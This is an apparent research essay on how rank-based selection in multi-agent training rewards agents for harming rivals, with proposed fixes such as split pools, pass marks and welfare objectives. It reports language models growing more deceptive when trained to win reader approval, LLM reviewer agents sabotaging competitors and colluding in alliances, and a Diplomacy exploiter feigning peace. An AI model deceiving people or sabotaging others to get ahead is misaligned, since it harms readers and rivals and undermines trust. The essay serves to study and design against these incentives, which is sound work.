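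Because the agents were prompted rather than trained, their behavior shows only how the models responded to two sets of instructions. It can't show what either scoring rule would teach over thousands of games. The wording of the instructions may have mattered as well as the incentives, since GPT-4 often mentioned its "citizens' welfare." The evidence is also limited to five ten-year games per condition, and most of the models played poorly. On a measure that multiplies the players' scores, only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players making random moves.

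Peaceful play also left the agents open to attack. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that starts by playing like GPT-4. After three in-game years, or once the other players have only ten units left in total, it switches to a program trained to win standard Diplomacy. When it holds more than ten centers, or two years remain, it switches back and disarms.

The researchers measured exploitability as the extra welfare points per year that a player gained by using this strategy instead of playing like the rest. They tested a lone exploiter in five different countries and found that it could profit at the others' expense. They also tested five pairs of exploiters, which conquered more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful member of a pair gained less than a lone exploiter. In one game, Germany took an English home center and built three new units while France, with a single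 unit, kept sending messages of peace. In another, Russia captured every Turkish center, and Turkey still reasoned that it had maximized its points by disarming.

The exploiter does not need a relative objective because, as in Gathering, an absolute score still rewards harm that benefits the attacker. A peaceful division of the map's 34 centers gives six players five each and the seventh player four. A conqueror with 11 centers and no units would earn 11 points a year, more than twice as much as any player in the peaceful division.

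### Competing for an audience

Competition can also harm people who aren't competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the version they preferred.

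In the simpler of two training methods, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers chose. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments on both versions. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the originals and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Market | Model | Win rate above 50% against the original | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
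|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but from such a low starting point that about 95% of the posts still contained none. The paper's abstract also pairs some gains and harms from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama under the simpler method, while the 14% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama under text feedback.

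Success and deception did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. In the only comparison that used human judges, the judges preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so at least some of the success with simulated readers carried over to real ones.

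None of this is spite toward a rival, because the model wrote each message without seeing the competing message and had no way to make it worse. The false information harmed the readers. Some campaign statements did become more hostile, for instance by accusing the "radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution, but they attacked a political group to win votes.

The study therefore shows a downside of competing for approval. It doesn't show that the comparison itself caused the deception, because both training methods relied on readers choosing between two messages. If El and Zou had asked readers to rate each pitch separately, an invented claim about a phone case might have raised the pitch's rating just as well.

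### People paid by rank

Economists have measured sabotage directly in laboratory contests where people can pay to reduce their rivals' output. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put 336 students into groups of one employer and three workers for 30 rounds. The employer could pay all the workers the same or give a larger prize to the one with the highest output. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Both cost the worker money, and high levels cost disproportionately more. Each point of effort raised the worker's own output by one point, and each point of sabotage lowered both rivals' outputs by one point. A random shock then raised or lowered each output by up to 60 points.

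With equal pay, a worker who cares only about money should choose no effort and no sabotage. With a prize, the worker should choose some of each, and more as the prize grows. In the main version of the experiment, whose instructions avoided words like "sabotage," the averages were:

| | Equal pay | Prize for the highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output per worker | 13.6 | 16.0 |

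The prize roughly doubled sabotage and raised effort by 13 points, but output rose by only 2.4 because the extra sabotage from two rivals destroyed most of the gain. Sabotage grew with the size of the prize, though at about half the rate the theory predicts. The employers chose the pay themselves, so groups with prizes may have differed from groups without. But in groups that experienced both, sabotage was also higher when there was a prize.

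The sabotage under equal pay needs a different explanation, because it cost the worker money and couldn't win anything. Some of it may have been confusion, or a way to hurt the employer, who earned more when output was high. Sabotage also fell in two cases where the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers described the setting as a workplace and called the act sabotage, its average level under equal pay fell from 5.7 to 2.3. Letting the group exchange messages cut sabotage from 11.0 to 8.2 even in rounds with a prize.

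Other experiments point to indirect harms. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe one by Falk, Fehr and Huffman in which a worker could destroy everything a rival had produced, and employers responded by offering smaller prizes. In another, by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, workers could influence how their rivals' work was measured, and expecting unfair treatment discouraged them from working hard. In a field study, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta examined a change in soccer's rewards that made winning more valuable. Teams took more shots afterward but also showed more signs of destructive play, such as yellow cards.

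In earlier contests that varied the number of rivals, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that group size had "virtually no effect on behavior." In the 336-student experiment, one choice hurt every rival at once, so a larger group would offer no protection. If the earlier contests worked the same way, their result is about what the theory predicts for relative scores. Otherwise, it seems to contradict the prediction that smaller groups encourage harm.

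### Changing the number of rivals

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying the number of competitors and the rules together. It simulates peer review at academic conferences where authors also review their competitors' papers. A reviewer can sabotage a paper by scoring it two levels too low, but the organizers audit 1% of dishonest reviews and ban the offender for two rounds. The conferences accept the top 27% of papers in each field.

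The researchers varied the limit on submissions. When every author could submit three papers per round, agents that calculated their own best interest sabotaged 10% of the time. When the limit depended on an author's past scores, they sabotaged 61% of the time, because a low score could also reduce how many papers a rival submitted later. Sabotage lowered the total quality of accepted papers by 1.5% under the fixed limit and 13.5% under the score-based limit. Changing what a score affects can evidently make a large difference, even when selection is always by rank.

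Enlarging the whole population made little difference. With a fixed limit and equal resources, sabotage reduced quality by 7.0% among 500 agents and by 6.4% among 5,000. In these runs, some random error in the agents' choices raised the level of sabotage. The larger population had more fields, but each still had 100 members, so no reviewer faced more rivals. This fits the theory, in which only competitors for the same places matter. Other runs that allowed sabotage varied the size of a field from 50 to 1,000 members. But agents in those runs could also form alliances, and the researchers reported the damage to the list of accepted papers, not how often agents chose sabotage.

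Li and colleagues also ran smaller conferences of 50 language-model agents, which responded less predictably. Switching from the fixed limit to the score-based one raised sabotage from 12% to 20% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but lowered it from 14% to 10% with Qwen3.7-Flash. Alliances had a much larger effect. DeepSeek agents in alliances of five sabotaged outsiders 75% of the time when told to maximize the alliance's acceptances. When told to count only their own papers, they still sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time, compared with 12% for agents outside any alliance.

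Evolutionary models vary the number of competitors more directly, but their results don't follow the simple prediction either. Two recent ones use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) compares populations of 10, 20 and 100. Above a threshold level of prejudice, spite is more common in larger populations. The paper measures how many times the whole population has turned spiteful by a given date, not how often individuals harm each other.

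*Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) also finds that small and large populations can behave in opposite ways, and attributes this to chance. Luck largely decides which strategy spreads in a small population, while payoff differences have more influence in a large one. Shrinking a population therefore increases the relative benefit of harming a rival and also makes selection less reliable.

No published study appears to have varied both the number of rivals and the selection rule while measuring harm that the attacker must sacrifice something to inflict. Li and colleagues allow such sabotage and vary the number of rivals, but always accept papers by rank. The evolutionary models vary population size under a single selection rule. *Permitted but Unauthorized* changes the reward, but has only two agents and no selection.

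### The missing experiment

The experiment could extend the pool test drawn from the biology of spite. Each run would divide 400 simple learning agents into pools of one size, either 2, 5, 20 or 40, and reshuffle them before each round of a game played for points. Agents would play only members of their own pool, and they would play the same number of games whatever the pool size. Fixing the number of games would give chance about the same influence in every run, and reshuffling would keep copies of one successful agent from gathering in the same pool.

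During each round, an agent could give up 1 point to destroy 10 points belonging to a random member of its pool. No one would receive the destroyed points, and the victim would keep playing as before, so an attack could never raise the attacker's score. Agents would have no way to recognize their copies or choose their victims. A dummy action would also use up 1 point but have no other effect. Subtracting the rate of dummy actions from the rate of attacks would correct for agents that press buttons regardless of the effect. The students' sabotage under equal pay suggests this precaution.

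After each round, the system would compare every agent with one other and sometimes replace the lower scorer with a copy of the higher one, more often when the gap was large. The other agent would come from the same pool in half the runs and from a different pool, which the attack couldn't reach, in the rest. Both rules would select for high scores in the same way, but only the same-pool rule would give an agent a reason to harm the others. The table shows the average effect of one attack on the attacker's lead over the agent it is compared with. The last column is for a variant in which an agent gives up 1 point to attack every rival at once.

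| Pool size | Compared within the pool | Compared with another pool | Compared within the pool, attack hits every rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +9 | −1 | +9 |
| 5 | +1.5 | −1 | +9 |
| 20 | −0.47 | −1 | +9 |
| 40 | −0.74 | −1 | +9 |

If the theory describes learning agents, attacks on single rivals should spread in pools of 2 and 5 under the same-pool rule and die out everywhere else. Pools of 10 and 12 lie on either side of the break-even point, but the expected effects there are only about +0.11 and −0.09, which luck in the game could easily hide. Some runs should begin with half the agents already attacking, because otherwise a lack of attacks might only mean that no agent had discovered them.

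The reward within each game needs to vary separately from the selection rule. In half the runs, agents would learn from their own points, which discourages the attack at every pool size. In the other half, they would learn from their points minus the average of the rest of their pool, which encourages the attack in pools of 2 and 5. Four pool sizes, two selection rules and two rewards make 16 combinations, or 160 runs with ten repetitions of each. The combinations in which either the reward or the selection rule encourages the attack and the other discourages it would show which has more influence, which can't be determined from the biological models.

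Another set of runs could use a fixed pass mark, the simplest form of the absolute selection that Macé and colleagues propose. As the agents improved, more of them would pass and selection would weaken, so the researchers would have to report how many agents they replaced in each round. Otherwise, a fall in attacks might be due to weaker selection rather than the change of rule.

With language models, the instructions would have to avoid suggesting a contest. In experiments by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, GPT-5-mini chose 4 points for itself and 2 for its peer over 5 for itself and 7 for its peer. It did so partly to keep what it called a "positive relative advantage," although the points it earned did not reward being ahead. A model that already prefers to be ahead may attack under every scoring rule.

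The most demanding test would be to change how much damage each attack does. If an attack destroyed 30 points instead of 10, the break-even pool size would rise from 11 to 31. Attacks should then spread in pools of 20, where they had previously died out, but still die out in pools of 40. Many things could make hostility decline as pools grow, but few of them would also produce that shift.

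## Can the incentive be removed while agents are still compared?

A developer can rank agents without rewarding them for harming rivals, provided that no agent plays against those it is ranked with. Oesterheld's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a tournament design based on this idea. The organizers split the entrants at random into groups A and B. Each member of A plays every member of B, and nobody plays within their own group. The organizers then rank each group separately by the points its members earned.

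### Why splitting the pool works

Suppose A1 and A2 are in group A, B1 and B2 are in group B, and A1 can give up 1 point to lower B1's score by 50.

| Ranking | Before the attack | After the attack | A1's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | B1 103, A2 102, B2 101, A1 100 | A2 102, B2 101, A1 99, B1 53 | rises from fourth to third |
| Group A | A2 102, A1 100 | A2 102, A1 99 | stays second |
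| Group B | B1 103, B2 101 | B2 101, B1 53 | none |

In a combined ranking, the attack moves A1 up a place. In the split tournament, it leaves A1 further behind A2 and benefits only B2, which A1 has no incentive to help. Splitting the tournament changes the attack's effect on A1's relative score from *h*/(*N* − 1) − *c* to −*c*, however large *h* is, because the victim's points no longer count toward the average that A1 is compared with.

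Conferences can apply the same rule to peer review by never sending reviewers a paper that competes with their own.

Splitting the tournament makes the ranking less reliable. In an ordinary tournament with 40 entrants, each strategy meets 39 others. After the split it meets 20 (the article says 19, but each group has 20 members). If most of the luck lies in which opponents a strategy faces, the uncertainty in its average score grows by about 40%. The split tournament needs only 400 pairings instead of 780, but playing each of them twice would only reduce the luck within games. Oesterheld notes that the loss of reliability matters less as the number of entrants grows, but the incentive to harm a random opponent is strongest in small tournaments.

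Oesterheld also worries that outsiders will rank the two groups together. If the organizers publish the strategies, anyone can run all 40 against each other and announce an overall winner. If they publish only the scores, a reader can pick the highest in either group. This comparison is unfair in a small tournament because the two groups faced different opponents, but it becomes more accurate as the groups grow. Once a combined ranking brings prestige, entrants have a reason to attack again.

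The organizers could instead publish each score as a distance from the top of its group. But if both groups contain nearly the same simple strategy, such as one that always defects, a reader can use it to put both groups' scores on one scale. Publishing only the rank order would hide more, but it would also hide how close the runner-up came, which makes second place less valuable and gambling for first more attractive.

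### What happens when selection repeats

Oesterheld's proposal covers a single tournament. In training, winners leave copies that play again, so the protection may not last. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) already analyzes an algorithm that trains two populations against each other. The algorithm selects and mutates each population separately, and each population supplies the opponents that determine the other's fitness.

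The closest test of repeated split pools was an experiment with people. In *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003), 162 participants played the earlier market game with three firms. Each participant kept one role, X, Y or Z, throughout. In each of 60 rounds, the experimenters formed new markets with one player in each role, and each player chose to make 20, 23, 30, 36 or 40 units. The players did not know how profits depended on output, but they could see what some of the others had chosen and earned.

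The three roles work like separate pools because an X player never meets another X player. Suppose every firm is at the Nash equilibrium, making 30 units and earning 900, and one X player switches to 36 units. That player now earns 864, its two rivals in the market earn 720, and X players in other markets still earn 900. The rivals have a reason to copy the switch because the player who made it earns more than they do, but the other X players have no reason to copy it because they already earn more than 864.

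| Whose results players saw | Long-run output in theory | Average output in simulations | Average output in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals in the same market | 40 | 37.7 | 33.0 |
| Both | 30 or 36, or also 40, depending on how players judge success | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| Players with the same role in other markets | 30 | 30.3 | 30.3 |

The differences between the three conditions were statistically significant and in the predicted order. The close match in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, since players choosing among the five options at random would average 29.8. The better evidence is that letting players also see their own rivals raised output. Showing players their own rivals corresponds, in training, to letting agents copy winners from any pool.

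Earlier computer simulations had suggested the same. In *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, Vriend (2000) used genetic algorithms, which select, recombine and mutate candidate strategies. When all the firms shared one population of strategies, output rose to the competitive level, at which no firm could profit from selling another unit at the going price. When each firm had its own population, output settled at the Nash level.

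Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, challenged that result. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, trace the disagreement to how firms evaluate their candidates. A firm that calculates what each candidate would have earned at the last market price ignores that producing more lowers the price, so it overproduces even though its candidates never compete with another firm's. A firm that actually plays its candidates can learn their effect on the price, but only over enough rounds. In simulations with 20 firms, strategies that played one round between updates had trouble reaching the Nash price, while those that played 50 or 100 generally reached it. A split pool therefore needs enough games before each round of selection, and overproduction alone doesn't prove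 that the split has failed.

### How the incentive can return

Merging the groups restores the original problem. Suppose the developer ranks all 40 agents together after every round. Firing the Cleanup beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, then raises the shooter's relative score by 50/39 − 1, or about 0.28 points. If the developer merges the rankings only every other round, an agent that fires once in every round gains 0.28 in one and loses 1 in the next, so shooting is a net loss. But an agent that can tell when a merged ranking is coming could save its attacks for that round.

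Copying winners across the groups is risky even if the rankings stay separate. Suppose a copy of A1 replaces a weak member of group B. A1 can now help that copy by shooting its rivals. Each hit lowers group B's average by 2.5 points, which raises the copy's standing by 2.5, while A1 loses slightly less than 1 against its own group's average, so the two gain overall. As in the biology of spite, this works only if A1 spares its copy. If A1 shoots at random, the chance of hitting the copy exactly cancels the benefit. Reshuffling the groups between rounds creates the same problem once a successful agent has copies in both, so the safest rule is to keep all copies of an agent in one group permanently.

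An agent could also harm its rivals through an opponent they share. Suppose A1 plays B1 before A2 does, and B1 learns from every game. A1 might teach B1 to distrust everyone in group A, or to attack first. If this lowers each rival's score more than it lowers A1's, A1 gains on all of them at once, so a larger group offers no protection. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) studies a benign version, in which an outside agent promotes cooperation by choosing rewards and punishments based on how they will affect the learners' next updates. An agent could use the same foresight to harm its rivals, although this would take far more skill than firing a beam at them.

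The developer can mostly prevent this by having every agent in group A play the same saved copies of group B. A1 then cannot change the opponents that A2 meets in that round. A1's games may still influence how group B develops later, but A1's descendants will face those opponents too, so they benefit only if they cope better than their rivals do.

The following procedure puts these precautions together for 40 agents. Its copying rule comes from the original population-based training of Jaderberg and colleagues.

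In one round of population-based training with split pools, pools A and B hold 20 agents each. Agents, weights and settings never move between pools.

1. Save opponents
     savedA = frozen copies of every agent in A
     savedB = frozen copies of every agent in B

2. Train on own points
     for each agent in A:
         play random members of savedB; reward = agent's own points
     for each agent in B:
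         play random members of savedA; reward = agent's own points

3. Score
     for each agent in A:
         score = its average points over G games
                 against every member of savedB
     for each agent in B:
         score = its average points over G games
                 against every member of savedA

4. Select within each pool
     for pool in (A, B):
         rank the pool's agents by score
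         for each of the bottom 4:
             choose one of the top 4 in the SAME pool at random
             copy its weights and settings
             change the copied settings slightly

5. Discard savedA and savedB and start the next round
```

Scoring takes 800 pairings, because the saved copies' points don't count and each pool needs its own games. That is close to the 780 pairings in an ordinary round robin. A three-player game would need three pools, like the roles in Apesteguia and colleagues' experiment, because with only two, agents competing for the same places would play in the same game.

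With separate pools, one population can get so far ahead that neither learns anything from playing the other, as *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that an agent's fitness is estimated from a sample of opponents that are themselves evolving, so a falling score may only mean that the opponents have improved.

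### A pass mark instead of a ranking

A fixed score threshold removes the competition for places without separating the agents, because every agent that reaches the threshold survives. In the earlier group of ten, the ninth agent had 40 points and could avoid replacement by giving up 1 point to push the eighth below it. With a threshold of 42, the ninth agent would already fail and the attack would only make it fail by more, while with a threshold of 35 it would survive whether or not it attacked.

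Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, provide evidence that selection of this kind can drive progress. They evolve maze-running agents alongside the mazes, with a minimum requirement for each population. A single run produced many kinds of maze and many successful routes through them. However, mazes cannot be used to test whether a minimum requirement prevents sabotage.

The number of survivors has to be free to vary. Suppose 30 agents pass but the computer has room for only 20, and the developer draws lots. Each agent that passed has a 66.7% chance of a place. Pushing one rival below the mark raises that to 69.0%, so a little of the incentive to make rivals fail returns. A developer with a fixed budget could keep all 30 and give each less training time, but then a rival's failure would free up training time for the rest. So the training time per agent must not depend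 on how many pass.

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats the level of the mark as a way to control how evolution proceeds. In Chromaria, a simulated world the paper describes, a creature reproduces if it settles somewhere with colors like its own. If nearly every agent passes, the mark no longer distinguishes between them, and if none do, the population dies out. Raising the mark as the population improves keeps selection going but makes each agent's survival depend on the others again.

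### Frozen opponents and fixed scales

Agents can be compared without playing each other if each plays the same set of reference opponents. These opponents must come from outside the competition, because a saved copy of a current contender that attacks everyone would also attack that contender's rivals and lower their scores.

The rule for scoring these games matters as much. Ranking agents by points earned gives them no separate reward for harming a reference opponent, but ranking them by wins or margin of victory does. For example, an agent leading a frozen opponent 10–8 would improve its margin by giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 5. The agents would then practice harming others even though the design protects them from each other.

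*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest, in which 25 teams built agents on the same language model, Gemma 2. The agents had to handle situations such as haggling over prices and deciding whether to join a strike. In the first stage, they played alongside frozen characters that the organizers had designed, so no entrant could hurt another. In the last stage, the best five or six agents (the paper gives both numbers) played with each other and were compared.

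That final brought back the incentive in a small group. With five finalists, an attack on one rival raises the attacker's relative score whenever the rival loses more than 4 times as much as the attacker. There is no sign that this happened in the contest, and most of its scenarios rewarded agents for finding mutual gains. Still, the organizers could have avoided the risk by testing the finalists on new reference characters. A developer who has trained split pools and must choose between the two winners can avoid it the same way. If the winners play each other instead, a hit with the Cleanup beam raises the attacker's relative score by 49 points.

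Agents can also learn the habits of particular opponents. Several Concordia entrants reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the 14 the organizers had held back. Stooke and colleagues tested their XLand agents on 11,746 tasks, which combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven fixed co-players, including one that never moved and one that acted at random. A large, hidden test set makes memorizing harder, but it takes work to build, and simple co-players may not reveal how an agent treats capable ones.

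Putting scores on a fixed scale removes the incentive only when combined with another design. Smith and colleagues rescale each score so that 0 is the lowest possible result in that scenario and 1 is the highest. This lets a developer use one pass mark for tasks worth 10 points and tasks worth 1,000. But if rivals play each other and the best ten survive, rescaling doesn't change the incentive. On a task with scores from 0 to 100, the Cleanup beam would take 0.01 from the shooter and 0.5 from the target, and shooting would benefit the shooter in the same groups as before.

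The scale must also stay fixed, which is difficult in games where nobody knows the best possible score. Stooke and colleagues estimate that score from the best mixture of agents trained so far and update the estimate as agents improve. They compare this approach to theoretical results that multi-agent problems can't have a fixed objective, because finding better agents and finding better ways to test them are the same task. A developer can still freeze the scale during each round of selection and update it only between rounds, so that an agent can't change the standard used to score its rivals in that round.

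### Larger populations and safer environments

Adding agents weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. With 40 agents, an attack on one random rival is worthwhile only if the rival loses more than 39 times as much as the attacker. With 1,000 agents, the rival must lose more than 999 times as much. A full round robin would grow from 780 pairings to 499,500, though 10,000 would be enough if each agent met only 20 random opponents.

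How well the population is mixed matters as much as its size. The developer should compare each agent with the whole population instead of only its recent opponents, and hide opponents' identities so that agents can't single out close rivals. Neither step prevents actions that hurt everyone at once, such as flooding a market, or keeps copies of an agent from recognizing each other by how they play.

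The remaining option is to keep the scoring and change the game so that harming a rival is impossible or loses the attacker points. Liu and colleagues, for example, turned off physical contact in their soccer game. The threshold also gives the minimum loss needed to remove the incentive. With 40 agents, a shot that takes 50 points from one random rival stops benefiting the shooter once the shooter loses more than 1.28 points by taking it. This minimum is higher in smaller groups.

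Macé and colleagues suggest removing some games, including those in which one player's boldness makes boldness less worthwhile for the other. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and the more likely one is to keep going, the more reason the other has to swerve. An agent known to accept a crash can profit from that reputation even if it is judged only on its own points, so changing the scoring wouldn't be enough. The difficulty is finding replacements that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues exempt safety methods that rely on adversarial play, such as debate.

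Designers can remove only the attacks they know about. If agents can interfere with each other through ordinary tools, as in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, they may be able to do the same damage with another tool after one is taken away.

None of these scoring designs discourages attacks that raise the attacker's own points, such as removing a rival to collect its apples. The table therefore covers only harm done to get ahead of a rival.

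| Design | Incentive removed | Extra computation | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split pools in one tournament | Harming an opponent to improve one's rank | None; about half the pairings of a round robin, but a noisier ranking | Outsiders can publish a combined ranking |
| Split pools in repeated training | The same, in every round | Little; 800 pairings instead of 780 with saved opponents | Merged rankings, copies in both pools, or opponents that an agent can steer |
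| Fixed pass mark with any number of survivors | Harming a rival to take its place | None for scoring, but the population can grow | A limit on places, a shared training budget or a rising mark |
| Frozen reference opponents | Harming rivals, since they never meet | Games for each agent against every reference, plus the work of building the set | Ranking by wins or margins rewards harm to the references; agents may exploit their habits |
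| Fixed scale for each task | None on its own | Little if the best possible score is known | Rivals that play each other keep the same incentive |
| Larger, well-mixed population | Attacks on one random rival that take no more than *N* − 1 times their cost | Grows with the number of agents, and much faster in a full round robin | Harm to everyone at once, targeted attacks and cooperation among copies |
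| No cheap ways to harm | Attacks that the designer has blocked or made too expensive | Little, but more design work | Attacks that the designer didn't foresee |

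## What do welfare-based objectives change?

Split pools, pass marks and frozen opponents remove the reward for getting ahead of a rival, but they still reward an attack that earns the attacker points. One example is the attack in which A gives up 1 point to win 3 of the 5 that B loses, which changes the score from 10–8 to 12–3. An absolute objective favors this attack, but an objective that adds the two scores does not, because their total falls from 18 to 15. A welfare objective counts the victim's loss against the attack even when the attacker gains, and the weight of that loss depends on how the objective combines the scores.

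### The sum, the product and the minimum

Three ways of combining scores are common. The sum adds them. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them. The minimum is the score of the worst-off agent. Suppose three agents can reach any of these outcomes:

| Scores | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 6 and 1 | 27 | 120 | 1 |
| 12, 8 and 2 | 22 | 192 | 2 |
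| 5, 5 and 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Each objective is highest in a different row. A point adds the same amount to the sum whoever earns it. The product responds to proportional changes, so doubling the poorest agent's score from 1 to 2 raises the product as much as doubling the richest agent's from 20 to 40. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's score.

An advantage of the product is that the scale of each agent's score doesn't matter. If one agent's points come in units ten times as large, every product grows tenfold and the ranking of outcomes stays the same, whereas that agent would dominate the sum. But the product is unsuitable when scores can reach zero or below. A single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other agents score, and two agents on −5 have the same product as two agents on 5. In a game like Cleanup, where an agent loses 50 points each time it is hit,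 a developer would have to measure scores from a minimum that no agent can fall below.

An attack that lowers both the attacker's and the victim's scores can't raise the sum or the minimum, or the product if all scores stay positive. But it may leave the minimum unchanged. In the first row, if the agent with 20 points gives up 1 to take 5 from the agent with 6, the scores become 19, 1 and 1, and the minimum is still 1. An agent trained only on the minimum would be indifferent to this attack. A welfare objective can also favor harming one agent when another benefits. For example, the sum rises if one agent loses 5 points and another gains 6.

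The choice of measure also affects which training method looks best. In the Clean Up experiments of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), some learners can see the other agents' rewards and others can't. Two methods that use the others' rewards earn the highest group total but leave their poorest agent at zero for the whole run. Versions that don't use this information earn a lower total but raise the poorest agent to about 83. They also score much higher on a version of the Nash product, at about 215 against 60. In another of the paper's games, whoever pulls a lever so that the group can escape loses a point in every episode, so the lowest score is −1 whenever the group succeeds. If everyone would earn zero by staying put, escaping would score worse on the minimum.

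### Selecting policies on their own score and motives on the group's

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, combined individual and group selection in one system. They trained 50 agents, which played five at a time in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, each lasting 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples worth 1 point each grow only if some agent leaves the apple field to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby and stop growing back once a patch is bare. In both games an agent can tag another, which deducts 1 point from the tagger and 50 from its target.

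Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its moves, and a much smaller reward network. The reward network computes an extra reward from the points each of the five players has recently earned, and the system adds this to the agent's own points during learning. Depending on its settings, the reward network could reward or penalize the agent when another player collects apples. The agent learns from the combined reward while it plays, and evolution adjusts the reward network more slowly.

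In the main version, the system draws five policies and one shared reward network for each game. It then copies each policy according to its own points, but copies reward networks according to the five players' total. Wang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. In one, every agent had its own reward network, which the system selected on that agent's points alone. In another, the system also grouped cooperative agents together instead of mixing everyone at random.

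| Reward network | Who plays together | Group total in Cleanup | Group total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Similar cooperativeness | Same as above | Same as above |
| One per agent | Random | No better than with none | Moderately better than with none |
| One per agent | Similar cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five | Random | As high as with cooperative grouping | As high as with cooperative grouping |

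In Harvest, the group gets a total of 400 if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. The shared network also matched an earlier reward formula, which a team including some of the same researchers had designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality.

Separate reward networks fail under random matching because of free riding. If an agent gives up 10 apples to clean, and cleaning produces 30 more apples that the five players share equally, the cleaner has a net loss of 4, the others gain 6 each, and the group gains 20. A reward network that makes its agent clean therefore lowers that agent's score and raises everyone else's, so individual selection removes it. A shared network that makes all five players willing to clean is scored on the apples they all collect.

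Grouping cooperative agents together solves the same problem, but it needs a reliable signal of which agents are cooperative. In Cleanup, the system used the time an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's score fell below the group's average. By that measure, an agent would look cooperative just after another agent had tagged it, because it would have lost 50 points.

Sharing one reward network within a game also prevents one form of sabotage. Selection ranks reward networks by their group totals, but two of them never appear in the same game, so one can't raise its rank by making a rival's players do badly. Separate copies of a game give the same protection in ordinary population-based training. The protection is not quite complete, because policies pass from one reward network to another and keep the behavior they have learned.

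Agents needed different motives in different games. In Cleanup, it was enough for them to value other players' rewards. The networks that evolved in Harvest had two strong components of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think may have kept agents from over-harvesting.

### Why the tagging results don't test the threshold

In Harvest, agents with the shared network tagged each other less than agents with separate networks did. Tagging was much rarer overall in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers in the text.

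The policies competed in a population of 50, so the threshold from the theory of spite applies to them. A tag takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from one of its 49 rivals, which lowers the rivals' average by 50/49, or about 1.02. The agent's relative score rises by only about 0.02 points. Selection could hardly act on so small an advantage when a single tag changes the victim's return by 50 points. Agents also learn from their own points, so the 1-point loss discourages tagging each time. The theory therefore predicts that selection among the policies creates little pressure toward tagging, which fits the low rates in Cleanup.

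But the threshold was the same in every version of the experiment, so it can't explain why some agents tagged more than others. The reward network differed between versions, and even selecting it on the group's return didn't guarantee low levels of tagging. Wang and colleagues tried a version of the shared network that used the rewards players expected to earn instead of those they had recently earned. Although the selection rule was the same, this version performed worse, was less stable, and came with more tagging in Harvest.

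Tags can also have other purposes. The designers included them partly so that agents could punish free riders, and an agent may gain apples if its tags keep others away. A proper test would vary only the population size. A tag would raise the tagger's relative score by about 4.6 points with 10 agents but lower it by 0.75 with 200.

### Language models that share one reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt to train agents on a group's return. One language model plays every member of an organization of one chief executive and up to eight specialists, whom the chief executive hires. The members divide up tasks such as software projects and financial research, and write to each other on a message board. The training signal is the total reward the organization earns before a deadline, and it applies equally to every word any member wrote.

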